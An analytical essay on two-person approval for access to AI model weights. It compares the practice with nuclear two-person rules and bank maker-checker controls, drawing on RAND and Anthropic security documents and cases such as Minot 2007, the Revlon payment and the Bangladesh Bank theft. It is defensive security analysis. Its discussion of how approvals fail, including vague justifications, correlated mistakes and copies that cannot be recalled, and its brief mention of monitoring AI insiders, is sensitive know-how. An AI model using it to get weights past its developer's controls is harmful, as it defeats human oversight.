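# Approving access to AI model weights: where nuclear and banking precedents fail

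## What is being guarded, and what an approval does

Model weights are the learned numbers that make a trained AI model work. A developer produces them by passing a vast amount of text and other data through a network of simple calculations and repeatedly adjusting the network's numbers until its outputs become useful. The final numbers are stored in files. To a first approximation, those files are the model, because anyone who has them and enough hardware can run it. Developers who want to keep control of a model therefore have to decide who can access its weights. One rule they use is two-person approval, which requires a second authorised person to consent to an action or be present for it. Nuclear forces and banks used such rules long before AI developers did. How well the rule protects the weights depends on what a mistaken approval releases.

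### The file and what its holder can do

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the US research organisation RAND, estimated that the weights of a frontier model (one of the most capable of its day) already took up terabytes of storage and would keep growing. A trillion weights stored at two bytes each take up two terabytes. That much data would be hard to send out through a company's network unnoticed, but it fits on a drive small enough for a coat pocket.

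Creating a model's weights costs far more than using them. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models, and data and research added to those costs. A thief avoids all these costs and, according to RAND, needs only computing power and the model's architecture to use the weights. RAND put the cost of computing power at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The architecture is the layout of calculations that use the weights. It is hard to keep secret because so many employees need to know it, and a thief may be able to work it out from the weights.

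Theft also removes most of what makes a commercial model safe to offer to strangers. A developer that sells access runs programs that check what goes in and comes out and block some of it, keeps logs, investigates misuse, and can close accounts. These safeguards run on the developer's machines and are not part of the model file, so a stolen copy comes without them. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), which describes the measures under which the company launched its model Claude Opus 4, gives this as the main reason for guarding weights. Someone running a stolen copy on outside hardware would get the long, unmonitored sessions that Anthropic thinks a would-be weapon maker needs.

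The training that makes a model refuse certain requests is one safeguard that stays in the weights when they are copied, but it doesn't help much. Thiergart (2025) pointed out in *Security*, a conference talk on protecting data centres and weights, that whoever steals the weights can remove that training.

### Four kinds of access

"Access to the weights" covers several quite different permissions, and an approver may face a request for any of them:

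- Using the model through an interface. The requester sends text and gets text back, and the weights stay where they are. Someone with enough of the answers can train an imitation, which RAND counts as a threat in its own right, but the imitator doesn't have the file.
- Running code beside the weights. Engineers who make a model faster, and researchers who train it further, need their programs on the machines that hold it in memory. Whether such a program can carry off a copy depends on what it can read, where it can write, and whether anyone has looked at it first.
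- Reading the weights in plaintext, that is, in unencrypted form. Plaintext access is all a person needs to make a usable copy.
- Moving a copy, say to a new data centre or to a cloud company that will serve the model to customers. Here the copy is the whole purpose of the request, and the danger lies in where it goes and who controls the place.

An approval is copy-releasing if granting it wrongly lets a usable copy of the weights leave the developer's control. Approval to use the model through an interface is not copy-releasing. Approval to move a copy is, and so is approval for plaintext access unless something else stops the data from getting out. Approval to run code beside the weights may or may not be copy-releasing, and much of the ordinary work at an AI company consists of running such code.

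Which side it falls on is partly a matter of engineering. RAND observed that most uses of weights don't require free access to read the whole file, so a developer can put a copy-resistant interface in between: software that lets an authorised user do the job and little else. RAND also wanted any code that touches the weights to be small, simple and built from well-established parts. Anthropic announced a plan along these lines in October 2024, promising researchers good tools that would give them no direct access to the weights. A developer that instead lets researchers run whatever they like on those machines has made every such request a copy-releasing one, whatever the form on the approver's screen calls it. (Caps on outbound data and isolated networks for the weights can move the line as well.)

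### The parts of an approval

Suppose an engineer needs to find out why a model produces garbled text on a new type of chip, and suspects a fault in how the weights load. The engineer is the requester, and the person who must consent is the approver. A requester can also be a program, which matters more as AI systems do more of the engineering. Five things have to go right.

The engineer makes a request. The approver sees some information about it, perhaps a name and a line of explanation, or perhaps the code that will run. If the approver says yes, a system allows an action, such as opening a connection to certain machines for two hours. Afterwards, a person or program may check what the engineer did against the request.

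The approver's judgment, the system that grants access, and the later check can each fail while the others work. Even a careful approver has almost no basis for a decision if the request says only "debugging inference", since an honest engineer and a thief would type the same thing. The approver can judge a request correctly and the system can still release more than the request described if the closest available permission covers every model on the cluster. A later check can establish that someone took a copy of the weights and when, but it can't recover the copy.

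Anthropic has described its own version, covering the request, the judgement and the action released in this outline. An employee who needs access to weights must authenticate with a physical security key (a small device that shows the account's owner is present), give a justification, and get a second party's authorisation at the time of the request. Permission expires automatically after a limited period. Anthropic does not say what the second party sees besides the justification, or who qualifies as a second party. The approver is presumably a colleague, since the 2024 plan referred to approval by an employee and the 2025 account to peer review.

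The expiry ends the engineer's access, so an intruder who takes over the account next week can't use it to reach the weights. But a copy made in the first ten minutes would still be usable after the access expires.

Some of the benefit doesn't depend on the approver's judgement. Anthropic said in 2024 that its purpose was to eliminate persistent, high-privilege access to weights, and in 2025 that the control made access easier to monitor. If nobody has standing access, every access begins with a dated request that somebody can look up later, and an attacker who has captured one account still has to produce the physical key and get past a second person. Those gains remain even if the approver always says yes, but such an approver can't stop a request that should never have gone through, which is what people usually expect a two-person rule to do.

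An approver can err by approving a bad request or refusing a good one. The share of bad requests that get approved is the miss rate, which is a better measure than overall accuracy because bad requests are presumably rare. If one request in ten thousand is bad, an approver who consents to everything is right 99.99 percent of the time but has a miss rate of 100 percent. Refusing everything brings the miss rate to zero but stops the work, so the share of good requests refused has to be measured too. An engineer whose good request is refused complains within the hour, but a wrong approval looks the same as a right one until the stolen model turns up, which may never happen.

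### Whom the published rule covers

In its July 2023 post *Frontier Model Security*, Anthropic wrote that it was putting two-party controls in place. By May 2025, Anthropic listed more than 100 security controls, including two-party authorisation for weight access, which it classed with those that follow the established practice of other security-conscious organisations. The controls belong to AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of protections the company then required for models above certain levels of dangerous capability.

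Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risk, took effect that same month and listed the attackers ASL-3 had to work against. Criminal hackers, terrorist groups and corporate spies were in scope. Internal employees were too, but a footnote made an exception for some of them. Insider risk comes from people with legitimate access who misuse it, or who are tricked or coerced into misusing it. The footnote called this risk "basic" when the person had no access to the systems that process weights, and "sophisticated" when the person had such access or could request it for a limited time. Anthropic put sophisticated insider risk out of scope, along with insiders compromised by a state.

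Under that footnote, anyone who can request access to those systems is "sophisticated", regardless of skill. In the security standard, Anthropic therefore made no promise about the people whose requests the second party was there to judge. Earlier wording had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", and Anthropic called the change a minor revision. That was probably true for most of the standard, but the change removed the central case that two-person approval addresses. The control may still have been in place and useful against such people, but Anthropic did not claim to be highly protected against them.

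The number of people the exclusion covered was disputed. Habryka, writing on the forum LessWrong, argued that executives at the cloud companies hosting Anthropic's models have access to machines that process weights, so either the commitment covered them or "insider" had stretched to include outsiders. He estimated that the exclusion, read broadly, applied to 2,000 to 3,000 people, where he and others had pictured 50 to 100. A member of Anthropic's staff replied that the broad reading was natural enough, but doubted that thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access to weights. The staff member had taken "sophisticated" to mean people authorised to use the weights themselves, and could not find out why the policy referred to systems that process them. Habryka has the stronger argument about the text, but the reply makes a fair point about substance. People can have authorised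 access to something and still be unable to take it, and that depends more on the machinery around them than on their job title.

RAND's five security levels provide a measure from outside the company. A system at SL1 can likely stop amateurs, SL2 most opportunistic attacks by professionals, SL3 cybercrime syndicates and insiders, SL4 most standard operations by the leading state hacking groups, and SL5 the top-priority operations of the most capable states. RAND considered SL5 out of reach in 2024. Multiparty authorisation first appears at SL3, whose definition includes disgruntled employees and does not exempt those with access to weights. (SL3 and ASL-3 belong to separate scales.) In May 2025 Thiergart, who co-leads an industry group preparing for SL5, offered her own guess that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3. No company had published anything to confirm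 it.

Anthropic has since rewritten its policy. Under *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force from July of that year, the company plans to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. The policy now recommends that the whole industry be able to resist malicious insiders "with maximal levels of access", up to and including the chief executive, once AI can automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams. Anthropic writes that it cannot commit to such recommendations alone, but it promises to delay development to make a strong safety case if it believes it is clearly ahead with a model of that kind.

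Anthropic's nearer-term plans rely more on checks made after approval. In the October 2026 edition of its safety roadmap, the company aims by January 2027 to keep central records of all its critical development work and have AI search them for worrying behaviour by insiders, human or AI. That would catch some wrong approvals, but it is poorly suited to a loss that nobody can reverse unless the search finds the problem before the weights are copied.

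### Four claims to test

The argument against adopting nuclear or banking rules for two-person approval without changing them rests on four claims about weights. All four sound plausible, but each could be wrong or matter less than it seems.

- Nobody can recall an approved copy once it is out. In other words the recovered share, the fraction of a loss that the victim can undo after a wrong approval, is close to zero. The claim would weaken if stolen models lost their value quickly, or if courts and hosting companies could suppress the copies.
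- Approvers are colleagues of the people they approve, and find it harder to refuse them than a stranger would. Soldiers and bank clerks have colleagues as well, so the claim needs some further difference in how those institutions choose the second person and what they tell that person to look for.
- The work rewards speed, so a refusal or a slow answer costs the approver something today while a wrong approval probably costs nothing. AI companies are certainly in a hurry. Whether the hurry changes what approvers decide is a separate matter.
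- Approvals recur thousands of times, and attention wears out. This one depends most on choices that the developer can still make, because the count depends on how many jobs really need a person near the weights, and only some of those can release a copy.

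## How two-person rules protect nuclear weapons

*Two-Person Control* (Pedersen, 2017), a history written at the US weapons laboratory Sandia, traces the nuclear two-person rule to businesses that guarded money long before anyone built a nuclear weapon. Today the rule mostly governs the daily work of moving warheads, replacing parts and opening storage buildings. Launch, which most people know from films in which two officers turn their keys together, is a tiny part of what it covers. A company that guards model weights also has far more routine work of this kind than work resembling a launch.

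### The two-person concept

Under the US Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013), nobody may be alone in a position to do something incorrect or unauthorised to a nuclear weapon. Units mark out no-lone zones, areas where at least two authorised people have to be present during any task, and control who goes in. Each member of a two-person team has to:

- hold certification under the Personnel Reliability Program, the military's vetting scheme for nuclear work
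- know the safety and security requirements of the task
- be able to detect an incorrect act or unauthorised procedure promptly
- have completed training in nuclear safety and security
- have an assignment to that particular task.

The third condition is the most demanding, because someone who watches a technician open a missile without knowing which parts the technician should touch doesn't count as a second person. Pedersen found no such condition in a 1979 report written for the US Navy, and concluded that watching alone had stopped being enough since then.

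The nuclear rule requires two people who both understand the job, so a manager or security guard who couldn't follow the work wouldn't qualify. Having engineers at an AI company approve other engineers' requests is consistent with that rule. If colleagues make poor approvers, the reason must be something such as friendship or a shared deadline, rather than their shared expertise.

The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2013) bars people from two-person teams that could reach a weapon if they have access to Sigma 14, a category of secrets about a weapon's vulnerability to deliberate unauthorised detonation, including ways to bypass its protections. Team members should be able to spot a wrong move without knowing how to defeat the safeguards. This is probably harder to arrange at an AI company, where the engineers who can best judge a request to run code beside the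 weights may also have built the access controls.

Under Air Force rules, a team must report a violation if a lone person in a no-lone zone could have tampered with the weapon, even if that person touched nothing. Someone who steps out of sight for a moment hasn't broken the rule, as long as they can't reach the weapon from where they are.

By that standard, many properly approved sessions with model weights would be violations. Anthropic has not said that anyone watches the work once the second party has authorised it. A nuclear team stays until others relieve it or it has secured the weapon, and each member must immediately stop any wrong procedure. The second person therefore judges the work as it happens, which an approver reading a request can't do because the request only describes work that hasn't started.

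Other rules restrict who can form a team. Two people who hold only interim certification, because their background investigations are unfinished, can't form one. The guard who controls the entrance can't also serve as the second person for someone inside. A visitor without the qualifications needs a full two-person team as escort. Teams may deviate from the two-person rule in an emergency that immediately threatens people or the weapon, but a war exercise doesn't count as an emergency.

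### Vetting, procedures and locks

Screening and continued monitoring of personnel support the two-person rule. Under the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015), a certifying official decides whether each candidate is fit for nuclear duty. The official reviews the results of a security investigation and the candidate's personnel file, gets a medical assessment, and interviews the candidate in person. Drug testing is compulsory, a new investigation follows every five years, and holders of some command-and-control posts face random polygraph tests. Everyone in the programme must report anything that might affect their own reliability or a colleague's. If the certifying official has doubts about someone, the official can suspend them, initially for up to three months. A decertification stays on the person's permanent record.

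The amount of scrutiny depends on what a person could do. Someone with access to weapons and technical knowledge of them generally holds a "critical" post, which requires eligibility for Top Secret information. A crane operator with access but no technical knowledge holds a "controlled" post, which requires only Secret eligibility. Anthropic's 2025 security standard did the opposite, leaving out the insiders closest to the weights.

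Written procedures give the second person something to check the work against. The Department of Defense forbids any deviation from them except in an emergency, and it certifies the procedures, equipment and software as well as the people. Without a written sequence, "prompt detection of an incorrect act" would depend on little more than a feeling that something looked odd. The engineer investigating the garbled-text fault can't supply such a sequence in advance, because each step depends on the result of the last.

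The Department of Defense's *DoD General Nuclear Weapon System Safety Rules* (1996) prohibits using a nuclear weapon for training or for troubleshooting, which includes confirming that a fault exists, unless a specific rule for that weapon explicitly allows it. Much of the safety comes from prohibiting such jobs, so that they never reach a two-person team. An AI developer could adopt the same default by requiring engineers to reproduce faults on a model not worth stealing, though some faults presumably appear only on the model being protected.

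Locks protect weapons when people fail or are overpowered. *Nuclear Command and Control* (Anderson, 2020), a chapter of a security engineering textbook, reproduces an account of how American control could look without locks. At an airfield in Germany, visitors found a German aircraft loaded with working nuclear weapons and ready to take off. The only sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. When asked what he would do if the pilot decided to leave, the sentry said he would shoot the pilot, and Agnew, one of the visitors, told him to shoot the bomb.

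A permissive action link is a lock that keeps a nuclear weapon from working until someone enters the right code. Pedersen quotes the aims that Jerome Wiesner, President Kennedy's science adviser, set out for these locks in 1962. The locks had to stop a single deranged person from using a weapon, keep legal and political control in American hands, prevent unauthorised use by American or allied forces in a crisis, and make a captured weapon useless to its captors.

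A lock can enforce the two-person rule if each person knows only part of its code. Pedersen describes one five-digit design in which each person set two digits and both knew the middle one. Either person could find the other's two digits by trying at most 100 combinations, which isn't many for an insider with time at the keypad. Anderson points out that a code split in half must be twice as long to stay equally strong when one holder turns traitor.

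A better method gives each holder a number and makes the code the sum of the two. Suppose the numbers and the code all have five digits, the first number is random, and the lock ignores any sixth digit in the sum. Either number alone is then consistent with all 100,000 codes, so its holder learns nothing about the right one. In 1979 the cryptographers Blakley and Shamir independently found ways to let any two members of a larger group rebuild a code, so an absent or dead officer needn't put the weapon out of use.

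These schemes are stronger than an "approve" button because one person can't complete the action alone, no matter how the rest of the system behaves. They still rely on the second holder to withhold their share when a request is bad.

### Launch, maintenance and theft

People who cite nuclear weapons as a model for guarding AI tend to run together three events that the military guards in different ways.

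A nuclear launch is extremely rare and irreversible, so the procedure can be as elaborate as its designers like. Two officers at a missile console must each turn a key. On American submarines, according to a 1987 study that Pedersen summarises, the crew first heard an announcement that launch orders had arrived. Two teams of officers then verified the orders, without the commanding officer, the navigator or the weapons officers. Finally, crew members with no part in the launch sequence handed over the keys they held. An AI developer could use a procedure this elaborate for an approval needed only a few times a year.

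Launch officers answer a narrower question than someone approving access to model weights. Only the President has the authority to order the use of American nuclear weapons, and the officers have to establish that the order is genuine, not that it is wise. They can do this by checking the message against a secret code. An approver at an AI company has to decide whether a colleague's reason is good and whether the colleague is honest, neither of which can be checked against a code.

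A colleague whose approval is required can use real judgement and refuse, even under extreme pressure. Anderson recounts that during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, American ships dropped practice depth charges near the Soviet submarine B-59. Its captain believed that war had begun and wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo. He needed the agreement of all three senior officers on board, and one of them, Vasily Arkhipov, refused. However, one refusal doesn't show how often officers would wrongly agree, and few organisations would want to depend on having someone like Arkhipov on every shift.

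Maintenance is routine by comparison, and a wrong move is usually not a catastrophe. The second person can interrupt it, and the weapon's built-in barriers remain if that person fails. According to *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of an official Department of Defense handbook, designers must keep the chance of a premature nuclear detonation below one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime under normal conditions, and below one in a million in an accident. Two-person teams also fit seals that visibly break or change if anyone tampers with a component, so they have a fair chance of discovering interference later and repairing it.

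Engineers request plaintext access to model weights as often as nuclear weapons need maintenance, but a wrong approval is as irreversible as a launch if nothing else stops the weights from leaving. Neither nuclear procedure was designed for that combination. The launch procedure would bring an AI company to a halt, and the maintenance procedure assumes that somebody can catch and correct a mistake.

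Theft is the event closest to what AI developers fear, and here the military has advantages that come from the weapon itself. A warhead is an object that staff can count, miss and search for. Anyone who moves one between custodians has to obtain a receipt. If thieves get past the guards, the forces responsible have to take any action necessary to regain control immediately, which is a sensible order because there is something to regain. (Thieves who copy the design files for a weapon leave the originals in place, and guarding those files is a different problem.)

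Unlike plaintext model weights, a nuclear warhead also has a built-in lock that stays with it if it is stolen. Anderson cites a design goal that a thief with the drawings and the skills of a national laboratory still couldn't set the weapon off without the code. Many weapons can also destroy their own vital parts if someone tries to force them.

### Minot, August 2007

On 30 August 2007, a B-52 bomber flew from Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana with six cruise missiles under each wing. None should have had a nuclear warhead, but all six under one wing did.

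The Defense Science Board's independent inquiry, *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008), found that staff at Minot had decided to send a different pylon from the one first scheduled. They changed the movement plan, but crews' daily working documents still listed the old pylon, whose warheads nobody had removed.

Four groups should have caught this. The crew that opened the storage building was supposed to spend about 45 minutes checking every weapon inside before any other work began. They didn't do it properly, and other workers were already hitching up the trailer in the meantime. The crew that towed the missiles, the aircraft's crew chief and the aircrew were each supposed to verify the payload again, but none followed the procedure. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Nuclear Wake-Up Call*, the officer who inspected the payload for the aircrew looked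 at only one pylon, the one without nuclear warheads.

Senator Carl Levin read out a list of seven failures at the hearing published as the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Air Force Nuclear Security* (2008), and an Air Force general agreed that the list was pretty accurate. In one of them, a deputy maintenance chief noticed that the pylon numbers didn't match and didn't tell his supervisor. About 25 people had failed in some duty.

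Nobody noticed the warheads were missing for more than 36 hours. The pilots didn't know what they were carrying, and no one at Minot had posted the extra guards required when nuclear weapons are on a flight line. The bomber then stood at Barksdale for nine hours before a local crew collecting the missiles followed the correct procedure and found the warheads. The general maintained that the weapons had been secure and in American hands throughout, but it was only by luck that no one else took them.

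Plenty of people were around the missiles, and the inquiry did not list working alone among the failures. But those people believed the missiles were harmless, and a no-lone zone protects a weapon only if somebody knows the weapon is there. An approver who sees "debugging inference" on a form relies on a label in much the same way.

Anderson uses the case against a tempting piece of arithmetic. If one person misses an error one time in ten, five people should all miss it one time in 100,000, since 0.1 multiplied by itself five times is 0.00001. That works only if the misses are independent. Suppose instead that the paperwork is wrong in one movement in a thousand and that everyone who trusts the paperwork skips the inspection. All the checks then fail together in one movement in a thousand, and a sixth check of the same kind changes nothing. (People may also look less carefully because they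 know that someone else will look, which is a separate problem.)

The procedures had weakened over years. The Air Force had stopped requiring crews to sign a formal document, with serial numbers, each time a bomber weapon changed hands, although it kept that requirement for the warheads of land-based missiles. Minot had gone from marking harmless missiles with placards and orange cones to using a sheet of paper somewhere on the pylon. Some crew members didn't think that "verify" meant going to look. Inspectors had noticed none of this. The US Air Force's *Blue Ribbon Review Report on the 2007 Minot Incident* (2008) still judged the service's handling of nuclear weapons sound but said it needed strengthening. The Defense Science Board was more critical and found a marked decline in attention across the Department of Defense.

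Minot was an accident, so it is poor evidence about how well the rule stops a determined thief, but it is better evidence about recovery. The Air Force got back all six warheads that went astray, then counted every nuclear weapon in its custody to make sure that no others were missing. Counting model files would not show a developer that its weights had been stolen, because copying the files leaves the originals in place.

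### What the rule depends on

The nuclear rule therefore needs an object that can be in only one place, and two people beside it who can see what the other is doing. An engineer usually reaches model weights over a network, and the approver may be in another building or country. A developer could put both in one room, or have the approver follow the session on a shared screen, but only for a small number of jobs. Fixed procedures have a similar limit. They work much better for moving a model to a new data centre, which engineers can plan line by line, than for research.

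The law backs vetting and discipline in the armed forces. Military personnel who break the central parts of the Air Force's two-person rule violate Article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice. After the Minot incident, the Air Force temporarily decertified 90 people and took action under the code against 13. An AI company can screen and dismiss staff, and stealing trade secrets is a crime. But an approver who carelessly consents to a bad request has usually broken only company policy.

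The last requirement is a willingness to wait, which even nuclear forces have struggled with. Work on a warhead in storage can safely wait a day, but a missile force that may have to fire within minutes has a reason to object to any lock that could slow it down. Anderson reports a claim by the nuclear analyst Bruce Blair that Strategic Air Command, which ran the American bombers and land-based missiles, resisted the policy of coded control and kept its missile codes set to eight zeros until 1977. Others dispute which code was set to zeros. The crews at Minot were under much less pressure, since they were handling a routine transfer that no war depended on, but they still thought 45 minutes was too long to spend checking the missiles.

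## How banks make second approvals work

Banks approve far more actions than nuclear units do and couldn't spend 45 minutes on each. They have survived approvals that were wrong by hundreds of millions of dollars. Their methods go back to the nineteenth century, when carriers and safe-deposit companies had to protect gold and customers' valuables.

### Two keys and the threat of a lawsuit

In 1855 the South-Eastern Railway Company was carrying gold worth £12,000 from London towards Paris. Pedersen's history traces two-person control back to safes like the ones on that train. Pedersen reports that the safes had two locks with different keys and that the company kept the keys off the train. A railway employee, William Tester, gave a career criminal named Edward Ager a wax impression of one key. The other key was kept in an unlocked cupboard in Folkestone, and Ager made an impression of it himself.

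Railway staff had weighed the gold in London. When bank officials weighed it again in Boulogne, one box was about forty pounds too light and the other two were slightly too heavy. The second weighing exposed the theft, and investigators worked out that it had happened between London and Folkestone. But they caught nobody until Ager confessed sixteen months later.

The two-key rule spread through safe-deposit companies. In 1878 the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania ruled on a case in which somebody with a key had emptied a customer's box, and found that the company had failed to take ordinary care. A committee of the American Bankers' Association took up the problem in 1904, and Pedersen concludes that the committee worried more about liability than theft. If a customer claimed that valuables had vanished, the company had to show that it hadn't been negligent, which was easier if no employee could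 have opened the box alone.

The committee advised companies never to keep a key to a rented box and to have two people present whenever the vault was opened or closed. It also advised having a second person check the hour set on the time lock, which keeps the vault shut until that hour, even to someone with the right combination. The committee complained that attendants often handled both keys while the customer was out of sight, and blamed this on "extreme courtesy" or lazy customers.

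In a 1914 US Supreme Court case, a company said that opening a safe-deposit box required the customer and the company to act together. The customer was a good second approver because they had valuables to lose and no reason to do the attendant a favour. An AI developer that asks one engineer to approve another's request gets a more expert approver, but the two engineers' interests don't conflict in the same way.

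Splitting access between two people does little against someone who can threaten both. In 1983 an insider at a Brink's-Mat warehouse near Heathrow told robbers which two guards each knew part of the vault combination. The robbers poured flammable liquid over the guards, forced them to give in, and left with three tons of gold.

Banks now call the wider principle segregation of duties. An American regulator's manual, quoted by Pedersen, requires two or more people to complete a transaction so that one can verify that the other's work was "properly authorized, recorded, and settled". Much of a bank's protection comes after the approval, as recording and settlement do.

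### One payment, from entry to recall

Suppose a manufacturer owes a supplier $40,000 and asks its bank to pay. One bank employee, the maker, enters the supplier's account number and the amount. A second employee, the checker, must then release the payment before the bank sends it. Banks call this form of two-person approval maker-checker. The software enforces it by blocking employees from releasing their own entries.

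The checker only has to decide whether the entry matches the manufacturer's instruction, which exists independently of the maker. Someone approving access to model weights may have only the requester's own explanation. Checkers still make mistakes, and in trading rooms control staff have deferred to the traders they were supposed to check.

Banks also limit how much each employee can approve, and require someone more senior or a third person to approve larger payments. Other limits apply no matter who approves a payment. The bank won't normally pay out more than the manufacturer has in its account or has arranged to borrow, and it may cap the daily total. These limits hold even if the maker and the checker are both dishonest, unless one of them can change the limits.

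Software then screens the payment by comparing the supplier's name with lists of people and companies under sanctions. It may also compare the payment with the manufacturer's usual payments. Staff investigate whatever the software flags. Screening can stop a payment that the checker was right to release, because an entry can match its instruction even when the instruction is fraudulent.

Then the money moves, which bankers call settlement. Large dollar payments often travel over Fedwire, a transfer system run by the Federal Reserve, the American central bank. Bangladesh Bank's *Complaint* (2019), filed over a theft from its New York account, described Fedwire transfers as same-day, and often instantaneous and final when sent. After settlement, a bank can't simply cancel a payment its staff should not have approved.

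Reconciliation can still find a mistake after a payment has been made. An employee who had no part in the payment looks for transactions that shouldn't have happened by comparing two independent records, the bank's ledger and a statement from the institution that carried the transfer. If money left without an entry in the ledger, the two won't match.

If the maker typed an extra zero, that comparison wouldn't reveal the error, because both records would show $400,000. The manufacturer would find it when comparing its own books with its bank statement. If the maker typed the right amount but the wrong account number, both comparisons might show nothing wrong, and the error might go unnoticed until the supplier called to ask where its money was. Each of these checks works because somebody holds a record that the original mistake didn't affect.

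The bank can then send a recall, a message asking the receiving bank to return the money. If the recipient refuses or has already spent it, the sender has to go to court. The bank's final loss depends on how much money was sent and how much it recovers.

### Citigroup's $81 trillion credit

In April 2024 Citigroup credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280, an error the Financial Times revealed in February 2025. According to Fortune (2025), a payments employee missed the error, and so did a second official assigned to check the transaction before it went through the next day. Neither needed any expertise to see that the amount was wrong.

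A third employee noticed a problem with the bank's account balances ninety minutes after the credit appeared, and Citigroup reversed the entry several hours later. CBS News reported in *Citi mistakenly credits $81 trillion to customer account* that no money left the bank. Citigroup disclosed the near miss to two regulators.

Citigroup said in a statement carried by The Independent that nobody could have executed a payment of that size, and that its controls had promptly found an error between two of its own ledger accounts. The first claim is easy to believe because no bank has $81 trillion, but that also makes the case a poor test of Citigroup's limits. A mistaken credit of $81 million would have been much harder to notice, and a bank of Citigroup's size could have paid it.

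The case is better evidence about where a second look helps. Two people looked at the transaction itself and missed the error. A third caught it by noticing that the balances had changed by an impossible amount, which required no knowledge of the original payment.

### The Revlon payment

Three people at Citibank, Citigroup's main banking subsidiary, had approved a different mistake in 2020, and that time the money left the bank. Revlon, the cosmetics company, had borrowed $1.8 billion from a group of lenders, and Citibank's job was to pass Revlon's payments on to them. On 11 August, Citibank's staff had to send the lenders some interest and keep the principal, about $894 million, inside the bank.

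The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit described the error in *In re Citibank* (2022). The easiest way to make the payment in Citibank's loan software was to enter it as if Revlon were paying off the whole loan, then direct the principal to a "wash account", an internal account from which no money left the bank. By default, the software would wire everything out. According to Citibank's manual, staff had to override this by entering the wash account in three fields (FRONT, FUND and PRINCIPAL), but the maker filled in only PRINCIPAL.

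Citibank required what it called six-eye approval, with a maker, a checker and a final approver. The maker and checker worked for Wipro, an Indian contractor, and the approver was a senior Citibank manager in Delaware. All three believed that filling in one field was enough to send the principal to the wash account. When the checker emailed the approver for final approval, he wrote that the principal was set to go there, so his explanation included the mistake.

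The three people differed in employer, seniority and location, which is more separation than most AI developers could easily arrange between an engineer and an approver. It didn't help because all three shared a wrong belief about the software, so their mistakes, like those at Minot, weren't independent.

A cruder control might have worked better. Revlon had sent Citibank only enough money for the interest, so the principal came out of Citibank's own funds. If the software had blocked any payment larger than the sum Revlon had sent, the principal would have stayed in the bank even if none of the three people understood the fields. Such a rule might have interfered with other transactions, though.

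Citibank discovered the mistake the next day and, according to the law firm Loeb & Loeb (2022), sent four recall notices over the next few days. Some of the lenders' managers returned about $385 million, but ten refused to return about $500 million (Dickinson Law, *"Bank Error in Your Favor" Only Works in Monopoly*, 2022). Citibank's notices therefore recovered roughly 43 percent of the money.

Citibank sued for the rest and lost in 2021. The trial judge relied on a New York rule that can let creditors keep a mistaken payment if it pays off a debt owed to them. In September 2022 the appeals court overturned the judgment for two reasons. The lenders had enough warning signs to know something was wrong, since Revlon's debt was trading at 20 to 30 percent of its face value and full repayment would have been astonishing. Revlon also didn't have to repay the principal for another three years.

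The disputed money remained available because a court froze it shortly after Citibank sued (Mayer Brown, 2022). Citibank also knew which investment firms had it, and a New York court could order them to pay. Even so, Citibank needed two years to win a ruling that the firms weren't entitled to keep the money.

After the 2021 ruling, Loeb & Loeb noted, lenders and borrowers began adding clauses to loan agreements that require recipients to return mistaken payments. In an article on LexBlog, Dickinson counted five publicly reported mistaken wires since 2014, each for hundreds of millions of dollars. That's very few compared with the number of payments banks make, although banks have little reason to publicise a mistake they reverse quietly.

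### The Bangladesh Bank theft

In the two Citi cases, honest employees made mistakes and the recipients didn't hide. Thieves, like those who attacked the central bank of Bangladesh in February 2016, are a harder test of second approvals. According to the complaint the bank later filed, North Korean hackers broke into its computers and stole login details, including those for SWIFT, the network banks use to send each other payment instructions. They then sent false orders to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which held the Bangladeshi reserves.

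Maker-checker offers limited protection against this kind of attack because someone who has stolen enough logins can act as both maker and checker. The receiving institution then gets an order that looks properly approved. Even so, most of the money stayed in New York.

| Approximate amount | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| $951 million | Thieves tried to transfer it |
| $850 million | It never left the New York account |
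| $101 million | The New York Fed sent it abroad |
| $20 million | A bank in Sri Lanka returned it |
| $81 million | Thieves moved it through a bank in the Philippines |
| $18 million | Bangladesh had recovered it from the Philippine losses by May 2025 |

The total comes from a Fortune report (2016), and the $850 million is that total minus the money sent. According to another Fortune report (2016), which drew on an internal Bangladesh Bank document, some of the transfers were stopped because of questions about the recipients. This was a screening problem, unrelated to whether the orders carried the right approvals. The New York Fed cleared five other transfers and only later marked them for review. Bangladesh Bank called this a "major lapse", while the New York Fed denied any wrongdoing.

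The Sri Lankan bank was another layer of checking, which neither Bangladesh Bank nor the New York Fed controlled. It noticed irregularities in the $20 million and sent the money back. The thieves succeeded in the Philippines, where accounts in false names already existed at Rizal Commercial Banking Corporation (RCBC). From there the money went to casinos and a gambling promoter, who received $30 million in cash.

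The thieves had clearly planned for the checks that follow an approval. They sent the orders as the Bangladeshi weekend began, when staff were less likely to notice and send a recall. Their malware could also delete transactions and change records, which would make reconciliation harder.

Recovery has been slow. In 2016 the Bangladeshi side said $15 million was within reach, according to GMA News's *DOJ files official claim for Bangladesh over $15M of stolen funds*, and another $2.75 million from other casinos was frozen. The Daily Ittefaq's *Court defers probe report submission to July 2* (2025) put the amount recovered at around $18 million. That figure must exclude the Sri Lankan money, which was larger on its own, so about $63 million was still missing nine years after the theft.

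In September 2025 a court in Dhaka ordered the confiscation of $81 million from RCBC, but the head of the investigating agency couldn't say when Bangladesh would get the money (The Financial Express, 2025). The order described the funds as still held at RCBC, but Bangladesh Bank's complaint alleged that all of the money had gone to casinos. Bangladesh Bank's lawsuit against RCBC was also unfinished in March 2026, when the New York Supreme Court was still ruling on which documents to seal (*Bangladesh Bank v Rizal Commercial Banking Corp*, 2026).

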